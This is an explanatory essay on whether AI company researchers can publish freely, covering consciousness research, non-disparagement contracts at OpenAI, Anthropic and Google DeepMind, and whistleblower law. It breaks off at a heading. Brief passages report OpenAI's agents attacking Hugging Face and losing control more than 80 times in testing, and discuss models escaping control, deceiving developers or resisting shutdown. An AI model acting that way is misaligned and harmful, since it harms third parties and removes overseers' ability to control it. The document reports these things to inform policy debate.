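Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher, is known for arguing that we may never be able to tell whether an AI has become conscious. In February 2026 he received an email about this from Aris, an AI agent that a Stanford student had set up to pursue its own research. *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Shevlin joined Google DeepMind three months later. It calls him the company's first in-house philosopher, although the philosopher Iason Gabriel already worked there.

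Shevlin still speaks publicly on the subject. In *Are Chatbots Conscious?*, a Prosthetic Gods podcast, he argued that no single test has ever settled whether an animal is conscious, and that evidence from behaviour and internal mechanisms builds up slowly. The conversation also covered historical parallels with building minds to serve people, an unflattering subject for a company that sells AI assistants.

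Another DeepMind scientist has argued the opposite, that AI can never be conscious. According to TMTPost's *DeepMind科学家万字长文*, the scientist thinks a computer manipulating symbols can simulate consciousness but can't have it. DeepMind therefore seems to let its scientists discuss consciousness publicly. But philosophical arguments and a podcast don't show whether the company would release an awkward finding from its own unreleased models, which would depend on its publication review.

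Google said it fired Lemoine for sharing internal information, and Shevlin presumably works under confidentiality rules too. Google may have changed its mind between Lemoine's dismissal and Shevlin's appointment, but the two events don't show that it did.

OpenAI has said less. KnowTechie reported in 2025 that the company was hiring researchers to study AI consciousness. That year, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behaviour, told models not to claim confidently that they were or weren't conscious. OpenAI shared Suleyman's interest in how conscious models seem to users. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote that the company would concentrate on this because there was no clear scientific test of whether models are conscious.

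### Who gains from each answer

AI companies have a reason to dismiss the idea that their models could be conscious. If a model can suffer, the company may owe it something, and the law may eventually limit how the company trains it, copies it or switches it off. Paying Claude, or getting its consent, would be expensive for a company that runs huge numbers of copies. Dismissing the idea can also help a company's image. The newsletter article *Industry reacts to Microsoft’s warning on seemingly conscious AI* suggests that Suleyman's stance makes Microsoft look pragmatic and responsible.

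But a company can also gain by raising the question. Hiring philosophers shows the public that its models are advanced enough to interest "serious people", as The Week puts it when describing fears of "ethics-washing". InternetUA's *Етика за мільйони* (2026) mentions a similar suspicion, that companies hire philosophers to look responsible to regulators without changing how they develop AI. A company could even use concern for a model's welfare to avoid scrutiny, by calling a persistent fault the model's own preference or refusing an audit on the grounds that the tests might distress the model.

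Anthropic has probably spent very little on its measures so far, such as ending a few abusive chats and running a blog for a retired model. They therefore don't show what the company would do if a model's welfare conflicted with revenue. Suleyman has an interest in criticizing a competitor, but he could still be right.

A research programme therefore doesn't prove that its researchers are independent, and a company without one hasn't necessarily suppressed anything. A published result that hurt a company's own position would be more informative. For example, Anthropic might find that everything Claude writes about its feelings comes from the constitution, or Microsoft might find something in its models that was hard to distinguish from pain.

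### What outsiders can't study

The neuroscientist Steve Fleming thinks this is a wonderful time to study the psychology of machines. But in *Unconscious by default?* (2026) he acknowledges worries about what academics can contribute when the newest systems keep changing and companies restrict access to them. Academics need a company's help to answer at least two important questions.

Anthropic could study how training shapes what a model says about itself. It could make three copies of Claude as it was before training on the constitution, then train one on the full document, one on a version without the passages on moral status, and one on a version stating that Claude has no feelings. Researchers would then ask all three the same questions about their inner lives and give them tasks in which they might disobey an order or resist being shut down. This would test both Suleyman's claim about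 circular reasoning and his claim about safety.

Outsiders can try something similar on models that anyone may download and retrain, but the results might not hold for Claude. Outsiders don't have Claude's earlier versions or its training data, and they can't look inside it to check whether anything resembling pain is active when it writes that it is distressed.

The other question is how often people come to believe that a chatbot is conscious, and what happens to them afterwards. Suleyman's 2025 argument depends heavily on the answer. Researchers can count believers with a survey, but they can't easily tell from it whether months of conversation produced the belief or whether lonely people were more inclined to it from the start. They need usage data and the ability to give different users different versions of the chatbot to find out. Microsoft could compare a version of its chatbot, Copilot,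 that avoids talk of feelings with one that doesn't, without having to decide whether either is conscious.

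## Contracts that forbid criticism at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Former employees could tell the public some of what outsiders can't find out, such as which questions a company avoided and why, but whether they do depends partly on what they signed. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back equity from departing employees who wouldn't promise never to criticize it. In November 2026, The Washington Post reported that researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain had a lifelong ban on criticism in their employment contracts. Both companies then made concessions, OpenAI more than Google. Reporters obtained documents from both companies, so the evidence about the contracts is good, but nobody seems to have identified a study that either company's contracts prevented.

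### OpenAI's exit agreement

A large part of OpenAI employees' pay was equity, a stake in the company that was often worth millions of dollars and "vested", or became theirs, as they worked there. Employees normally keep vested equity when they leave. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, called a threat to take it back "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

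OpenAI sent employees who resigned a letter about their "units", its form of equity. Anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, according to a passage of the letter quoted by Hasnain. Vox, the news site that broke the story, saw two cases in which the documents expired after only seven days.

She gave up legal claims against OpenAI by signing the release, and accepted a non-disparagement clause with no end date. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, quotes the main terms. She could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone that were reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. If she did, she would owe the company for all the damage it might suffer, with no upper limit.

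A departing employee also had to keep the terms secret forever, and even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Current staff might therefore learn of the clause only when they resigned, with much of their savings at stake. Outsiders could easily take a former employee's silence to mean she had no complaints.

If she refused to sign, OpenAI could cancel her units or stop her from selling them. Being unable to sell was almost as bad as losing the units, because OpenAI's equity didn't trade on a stock exchange and staff could turn it into cash only at occasional sales that the company arranged.

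Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AI that could match people at most tasks. He was prepared to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later promised to leave vested equity alone, which should have covered him too, but he made his decision before that. He remained under a nondisclosure agreement, so he could criticize the company but not reveal its secrets.

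### Kelsey Piper's reporting

Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said the provision should never have been in any document. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

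Piper's second story, on 22 May, made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day demand. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation documents for the company that held staff equity, and these gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel units or block their sale. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. His signature is weaker evidence than Gizmodo thought, since chief executives sign long documents they haven't read closely. Kwon's letter is more awkward for OpenAI, because the demand is in one plain sentence.

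Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew. The declaration was filed in April 2025 with a brief from 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the accusation to a court under his own name, so it carries more weight than an anonymous complaint.

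### Who was free to speak

OpenAI said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and release former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. It was hard to tell whom the company had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the papers, and found only five who had publicly reported their release.

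That count was probably too low. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received a release email and wanted to say so in public. But the secrecy term still seemed to apply, and saying "I used to be bound" would reveal that there had been an agreement. The former employee kept quiet until OpenAI's HR department gave permission, which others may not have thought to ask for.

The emails also differed. In one version OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another released the recipient only from non-disparagement and from a ban on recruiting OpenAI's staff. A third former employee, who had moved to the nonprofit METR, pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. An email from the company might not meet that condition.

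The post's title refers to a notice that some internet companies have published saying they have never received a secret government order, which they remove if one arrives. The post asked former OpenAI staff to declare publicly if they were free of the clause, so that the silence of the others would stand out. It expressed particular concern about former staff who now tested AI systems or advised governments, and doubt that anyone could evaluate OpenAI properly while under a duty not to criticize it. A commenter replied that people in such jobs already avoid publicly criticizing particular companies so as to seem neutral. That may be true, but a government adviser who finds something alarming can decide to stop being discreet, and doing so is a legal risk if she has signed the clause.

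### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, among them all four who were still at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because those focus on illegal activity and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

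- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- Staff can raise concerns about risks anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Staff can also discuss these concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

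OpenAI had already promised most of the first. The last would require far more, since it would let an employee break her nondisclosure agreement if she judged that the company had ignored her. Companies can fairly object that she might be wrong about the danger and couldn't take the secret back. The signers tried to address this by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff, but this is internal, and the signers had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and outside experts.

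In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, asking it to investigate OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The complaint was narrower than the letter but legally more serious, because [US law limits how far a contract can stop people from talking to regulators].

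### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on LessWrong to an allegation there that the company had paid at least one employee to promise silence and keep the promise secret. He wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement clauses by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had begun removing them in June, after Piper's stories, and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also said that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it, but conceded that some of the agreements had been unclear about this.

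He also said that Anthropic had never tied the clause to vested equity. The difference is important because an employee who turns down severance is no worse off than if the company had offered none, whereas OpenAI threatened to take what people had already earned. But the public loses the same criticism either way, and someone who has just lost her job may not feel free to refuse several months' pay.

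### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

One of the letter's signers was working at Google DeepMind when they signed it in 2024. More than two years later, some of the company's British staff still had contracts that banned them for life from criticizing it.

The clause became public through Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who worked on moving electricity through the grid more efficiently. She objected to Google's military work, especially its classified deal with the Pentagon and Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. When she shared news articles about it on internal channels, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". She and more than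 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive against the Pentagon deal, without success.

Liguori resigned on 20 October 2026 and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human". Biddle (2026) published an interview with her the next day in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori told the BBC that she had decided to disregard the ban, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). She told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to fire her over her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

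*'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (Ette Media, 2026) describes how other employees then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the company to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post examined one of the contracts, interviewed two employees and published the story on 3 November. One employee told the newspaper that the public often learns about harms from AI only when staff speak out (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

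A Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and had recently removed the ban on criticism after employment from contracts for new hires. Google left existing contracts unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Staff want those changed too. Google hasn't disclosed how many people have the clause.

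The A.V. Club implies that new contracts no longer restrict criticism at all, but Radar Digital and IBTimes UK say Google removed only the part of the restriction that applied after employees left. New hires may therefore still have to avoid criticizing the company publicly while they work there. Many employers expect this, but it covers the years when a researcher has the most to tell the public.

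Breese gives Liguori part of the credit for Google's retreat, and the timing supports this. Within about two weeks of her resignation, her colleagues had found the clause in their own contracts, protested and heard from the executive. Her part in the change for new hires is less clear, because that change was made "recently", which could mean before she resigned.

### How an unenforceable clause can silence people

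Google's clause may not be enforceable, and the former employee at METR had legal advice that OpenAI's whole agreement probably wasn't either. One Google employee told the Post why a company would keep such a term: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google may have had a more ordinary reason, such as a template that nobody had revised, but the clause can intimidate people whatever the company intended.

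Suppose the economist who studied call centres has left her AI company and wants to publish a critique of its research on jobs. Her lawyer thinks she would have a 90% chance of winning if the company sued. But defending the case might cost her $200,000 and take two years, and winning would only preserve her right to publish one paper. The company pays its lawyers whether or not it sues. She could sensibly drop the paper even though the law is probably on her side.

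OpenAI might not have needed to sue a critic to punish her, because it controlled the sales at which former staff could cash in their equity and could have excluded her from them. She would then have had to take the company to court, at her own expense, to show that the clause was void.

Google's assurance reduces the risk to former employees, but they have to trust that the company won't change its mind. A court might well hold Google to what the executive said. A contract amendment would settle the matter without a court, and Google would give up very little by making one if it never intends to enforce the clause.

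Concern for reputation can also keep people quiet, even if they aren't afraid of a lawsuit. The former OpenAI employee at METR didn't recall ever worrying about financial penalties and had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably still had some effect. METR needs AI companies to trust it with confidential information, so its staff want to be known for keeping agreements, including ones they dislike.

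### Staff who spoke out anyway

These contracts didn't silence everyone. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, wrote on the day of Piper's first story that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage explained his objections to OpenAI's publication review when he left that October, after the company had dropped the clause.

By 2026 public criticism had become much more common. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers who openly opposed their employers' positions and sometimes changed those positions. More than 1,000 people backed the "pacing the frontier" petition. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. OpenAI employees said they had helped push the company towards supporting regulation. OpenAI's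 president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized.

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, also resigned and publicly warned about AI in September, before Google had said anything about not enforcing the clause. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that Chughtai thought AI might be advancing faster than research on how to control it. Engels said advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. It isn't clear whether either had the lifetime clause. Even if they did, a warning about AI in general might not break it, since a researcher can give one without criticizing Google.

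All this is good evidence that AI researchers can criticize their employers, but the people who spoke out may not be typical. Curi attributes their influence to the shortage of top researchers, some of whom have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company has good reason to put up with criticism from someone it can't replace. A junior economist or a child-safety specialist has much less protection, and may need a reference from the manager she would be criticizing.

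These people mostly made public their own judgments. They explained why they had left, called for slower development or said that their company's precautions were inadequate. Liguori also described how managers had handled her complaints. She made a more specific claim, that an outside consultancy had advised Google against providing AI tools under Nimbus, but The Intercept had already reported this from internal documents in 2025.

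They still couldn't publish unreleased test results, withheld papers or usage data. OpenAI dismissed three researchers over sensitive information while tolerating open dissent about its policies. Employees could reasonably conclude that they could call the company reckless but shouldn't release the documents that would show whether it was.

### What a former employee can publish

A non-disparagement clause can restrict research as well as interviews. Suppose the economist repeats her old company's call-centre study using public data. She can publish if the company's result holds up, but if she finds that its method hid job losses, reporting that means criticising the company. OpenAI's clause covered statements "reasonably calculated" to harm its reputation, so a careful paper might have been safe, but she would have risked her equity by relying on that reading.

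Former staff could therefore publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones, in papers that look independent. Academic journals usually address such problems by asking authors to declare conflicts of interest. A former OpenAI employee could have declared her equity, but the secrecy term stopped her from disclosing that she would lose it if she criticized the company.

Removing the clause solves only part of the problem. The former employee at METR listed confidentiality agreements first among the things that discourage criticism of AI companies, and the companies' informal power second. A company can lose interest in working with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly against her, or make life harder for her friends who still work there. An outside researcher who depends on a company for data has reason to worry about all of this, whatever her old contract says.

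The economist's nondisclosure agreement would also limit how well she could argue. She might know that the company's published study left out the airlines that cut the most staff, but she couldn't say so.

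## What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws override some of these contracts, but mostly for people who report a danger or a violation to an authority. No law in California, the European Union or the United Kingdom gives a researcher at an AI company a general right to publish a finding that her employer wants withheld. EU and UK law sometimes protect a worker who goes public, but in the EU the information must concern a breach of the law, and in the UK a breach or one of a few other wrongs, such as a danger to someone's health. Neither would usually protect a researcher who published a study of job losses.

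### Who can report what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In late January, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The number has probably grown since.

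SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

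A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
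- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people could easily find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that the term could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. An economist who studies call centres almost certainly isn't covered. Contractors aren't covered either. Legislators removed them from the bill late in the process, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

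Employees outside this group can still use California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of any violation of law. That includes violations of SB 53, which bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Any employee who knows that her company's published summary misstates a bad test result is therefore protected if she reports it to the state.

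Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Luskin (2025) notes that it is unclear whether Congress counts as a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The list of recipients doesn't include journalists, academic journals or the public. A nondisclosure agreement can still stop a covered employee from publishing facts about a dangerous model that she is free to tell the Attorney General.

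In California, covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and any employee is protected when reporting a violation that has hurt nobody, such as a missing risk summary. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the law's limits when it reports that employees are protected only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe. But neither protection covers an employee worried about a smaller danger that breaks no law. The Institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths seems to fall below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

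If a company punishes a covered employee for a report, she can sue. She has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would scare her colleagues away from reporting. The state can also fine the company, but only up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. The lawsuit is the more serious deterrent, because $10,000 is a negligible amount for a company like OpenAI.

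### The first year of SB 53

Nobody seems to have brought a public case under SB 53's whistleblower section in 2026. The closest case is *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which relies on California's older laws. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. SB 53 wasn't in force then. To win under section 1102.5, he must show that he had reason to think xAI was breaking a law, and a belief that Grok was unsafe may not be enough.

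Outside groups have accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least twice. In February, a watchdog objected to its release of a coding model, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". In September, the Midas Project said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law would have protected an OpenAI employee who reported either suspected violation, and an employee would know much more than a watchdog does.

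SB 53 didn't cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It isn't clear whether any amendment followed. Congress could weaken SB 53, since a Senate draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

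Outsiders can't yet tell how many employees have used the law. The Attorney General's first anonymized annual summary of their reports is due on 1 January 2027.

### The proposed federal law

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, security flaws that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no 50-person threshold.

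Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that under the bill, a worker could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss. If her employer retaliated, she could get her job back and twice the pay she had lost. But the bill wouldn't give her a right to publish.

The bill was still in committee in June 2026, and there has been no sign of a vote since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want changes. As written, the bill might not protect evaluators whom companies contract to test their models, or employees who report violations of state AI laws such as SB 53.

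In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch describe a case that shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

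### EU, UK and securities rules

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2026 the AI Act has explicitly extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees.

The EU's whistleblower directive also protects some people who go public. Normally a worker must first report the breach to an authority and wait up to three months, or six in some cases, for it to act. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that the authority might be colluding with the company. If she needs to reveal confidential information to expose the breach, the company generally can't hold her liable. A researcher could therefore legally publish some withheld findings. But the directive works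 through the national laws of EU countries, so it offers little to researchers employed in California or London.

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who reports information that she reasonably believes shows a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. She must reasonably believe that reporting it is in the public interest. The conditions for telling her employer or a regulator are fairly easy to meet. To tell a newspaper, she must also believe the information is substantially true, act reasonably and not do it for personal gain. Normally she must have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. These conditions are looser for exceptionally serious problems. The Act voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so the lifetime ban on criticism in the contracts of some British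 staff at Google DeepMind couldn't lawfully stop one.

In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a nondisclosure agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. Former OpenAI staff could rely on it to tell the SEC that the company had misled investors, but not to tell the public.

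### Four findings

The table shows what a researcher could do with four findings her employer wanted to withhold. "Publish" means the law might protect her under the conditions above.

| Finding | California law | Proposed US law | EU directive | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon | Report | Report | Report or publish, if the company breached the AI Act | Report or publish |
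| AI agents broke into another company, and managers hid it | Report, if the company broke a law | Report, if the company broke federal law or ignored a serious danger | Report or publish, if the company breached the AI Act | Report or publish |
| A product is causing large job losses | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| A chatbot slightly harms many users | Report, if the company broke a law | Probably neither | Report or publish, if the company breached the AI Act | Perhaps report or publish |

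If the company had misled investors about any of them, SEC Rule 21F-17 could apply, but only to a report made to the SEC.

SB 53 fits the weapons case best. Suppose a safety tester finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and her managers plan to release it anyway. SB 53 bars the company from firing her for telling the Attorney General, even before anyone is hurt, but not for posting the test results online. A salesperson who reported the same results would be protected only if the company had broken a law, for example by publishing a false account of the test.

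It is harder to tell whether whistleblower laws cover the break-in. SB 53 requires a company to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If the agents only stole data, SB 53 might not require the company to report it. But the break-in may have violated hacking laws, or the company may have misled the public about its safeguards.

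California makes the second argument, under unfair-competition and nuisance law, in its November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An employee who gave the state those details would have a good claim to protection under section 1102.5, but one who posted them on a blog would not.

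Suppose the economist's study shows that airlines and banks cut a third of their call-centre staff within a year of adopting the company's chatbot. Under SB 53, job losses don't count as injury or property damage, however many there are. No law requires the company to release the study, so withholding it isn't a violation either. If the company had told investors that its customers were keeping all their staff, the economist could report that false statement to the SEC, but she still couldn't publish the paper.

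If a chatbot with 800 million users made one in 200 of them slightly more depressed, it would affect four million people. SB 53 wouldn't protect an employee who reported this, because the harm is mild, doesn't come from a single incident and isn't one of the kinds the law lists. California's general whistleblower law could help if the company had told the public that the chatbot was harmless, since misleading consumers is illegal. UK law looks more useful because it covers a danger to any individual's health, though a tribunal might not think a slight effect was enough. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health, so ignoring a study that found this harm might be a breach.

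The Meta researchers who went to Congress and federal agencies reported this sort of harm, along with more serious ones. In October three members of Congress proposed a bill, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies regulated by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Researchers who found harm would be protected only if they had also found wrongdoing.

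### Reporting a danger and publishing research

A whistleblower's report only has to give an official enough information to start an investigation. A paper gives everyone the method and results so that other researchers can look for mistakes, and it doesn't have to accuse anyone. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, so a finding reported to the Attorney General might never reach the scientists best able to check it.

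The Attorney General may not be able to do much with a whistleblower's report. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the office has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI.

If a finding involves no violation and no danger to health or safety, there is usually no official to report it to. Most research on jobs and on whether AI could be conscious is like this. Broader whistleblower laws would help with harm to users but would do little for these subjects, because a study can matter without exposing any wrongdoing. These researchers would need a right to publish, in law or in their contracts. For example, a company could have 60 days to remove trade secrets before the researchers release the paper. Universities often negotiate terms like this with companies that fund their research.

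### The case for narrow laws

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the law's limits to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that he took companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Another concern is that whistleblowers could reveal dangerous details, such as a method for making a virus. Very broad laws could also lead companies to show test results to fewer of their own staff.

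These are good reasons to limit what people can publish, but much weaker reasons to limit confidential reports. Telling the Attorney General how a model was trained doesn't give the method to a competitor. Federal law already protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation. The Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of hazards that break no law. Those industries also have trade secrets, so there seems to be little reason to give a contractor who tests an AI model for weapons risks less protection than one who inspects brakes.

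The 50-person threshold probably keeps out some trivial complaints, but New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person. The economist's paper on call centres contains no dangerous method, and she could leave any trade secrets out of the published version.

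## University professors who join AI companies

University professors can normally publish a finding without asking their employer, and tenure makes it hard to fire them for it. In 2026 some well-known professors gave up part of this freedom, at least for a while, to work for AI companies. The Atlantic counted at least 22. Most are on leave from their universities, and neither they nor the companies seem to have said what they may publish in the meantime. The best evidence on such moves covers AI researchers who left universities between 2004 and 2018. The number of papers they published fell by about 65% relative to researchers who changed universities, but this could be because they had different work to do rather than because companies blocked their papers.

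### The 2026 hires

Tiku reports that between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors who study what AI will do to jobs. Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google, and Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia went to Anthropic. All three are on leave from their universities. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is also on leave. He won the most prestigious award in mathematics in July and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

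Philosophers have also joined AI companies. Henry Shevlin went from Cambridge to Google DeepMind. Harvey Lederman, on leave from the University of Texas, joined Anthropic to work on "alignment and character" and said he would continue teaching at New York University, according to Daily Nous. Ben Levinstein was at Anthropic on leave from the University of Illinois, then decided to stay. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) asked whether this was the first time a tenured philosopher had left academia for an AI company. A reader replied that Lisa Miracchi Titus had already left a tenured post for Meta.

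Computer science departments have been losing people to technology companies for about 15 years, and some professors think the losses have sped up. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarises a report by The Information on the 2026 departures. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March, while on leave. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July.

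Two of these moves could make it harder for outsiders to study AI. One of Koyejo's doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded model that anyone can download, and Jain had worked on training methods for small open models. Researchers outside the companies rely on open models because they can retrain and inspect them. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing, worries that the departures will weaken open models in the West just as Chinese ones are improving.

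Professors who take leave to join AI companies may not return. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's computing power and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, worries about losing faculty, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Two of her professors, Jones and Andrew Hall, are away this year.

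Professors can also work for a company part-time. Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep their university posts. Some professors said this was still as common, while one at New York University thought competition for staff had made it rarer. A part-time professor can still do research at the university that the company doesn't direct, but she can't use what she learned in confidence at the company.

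### What they have agreed to

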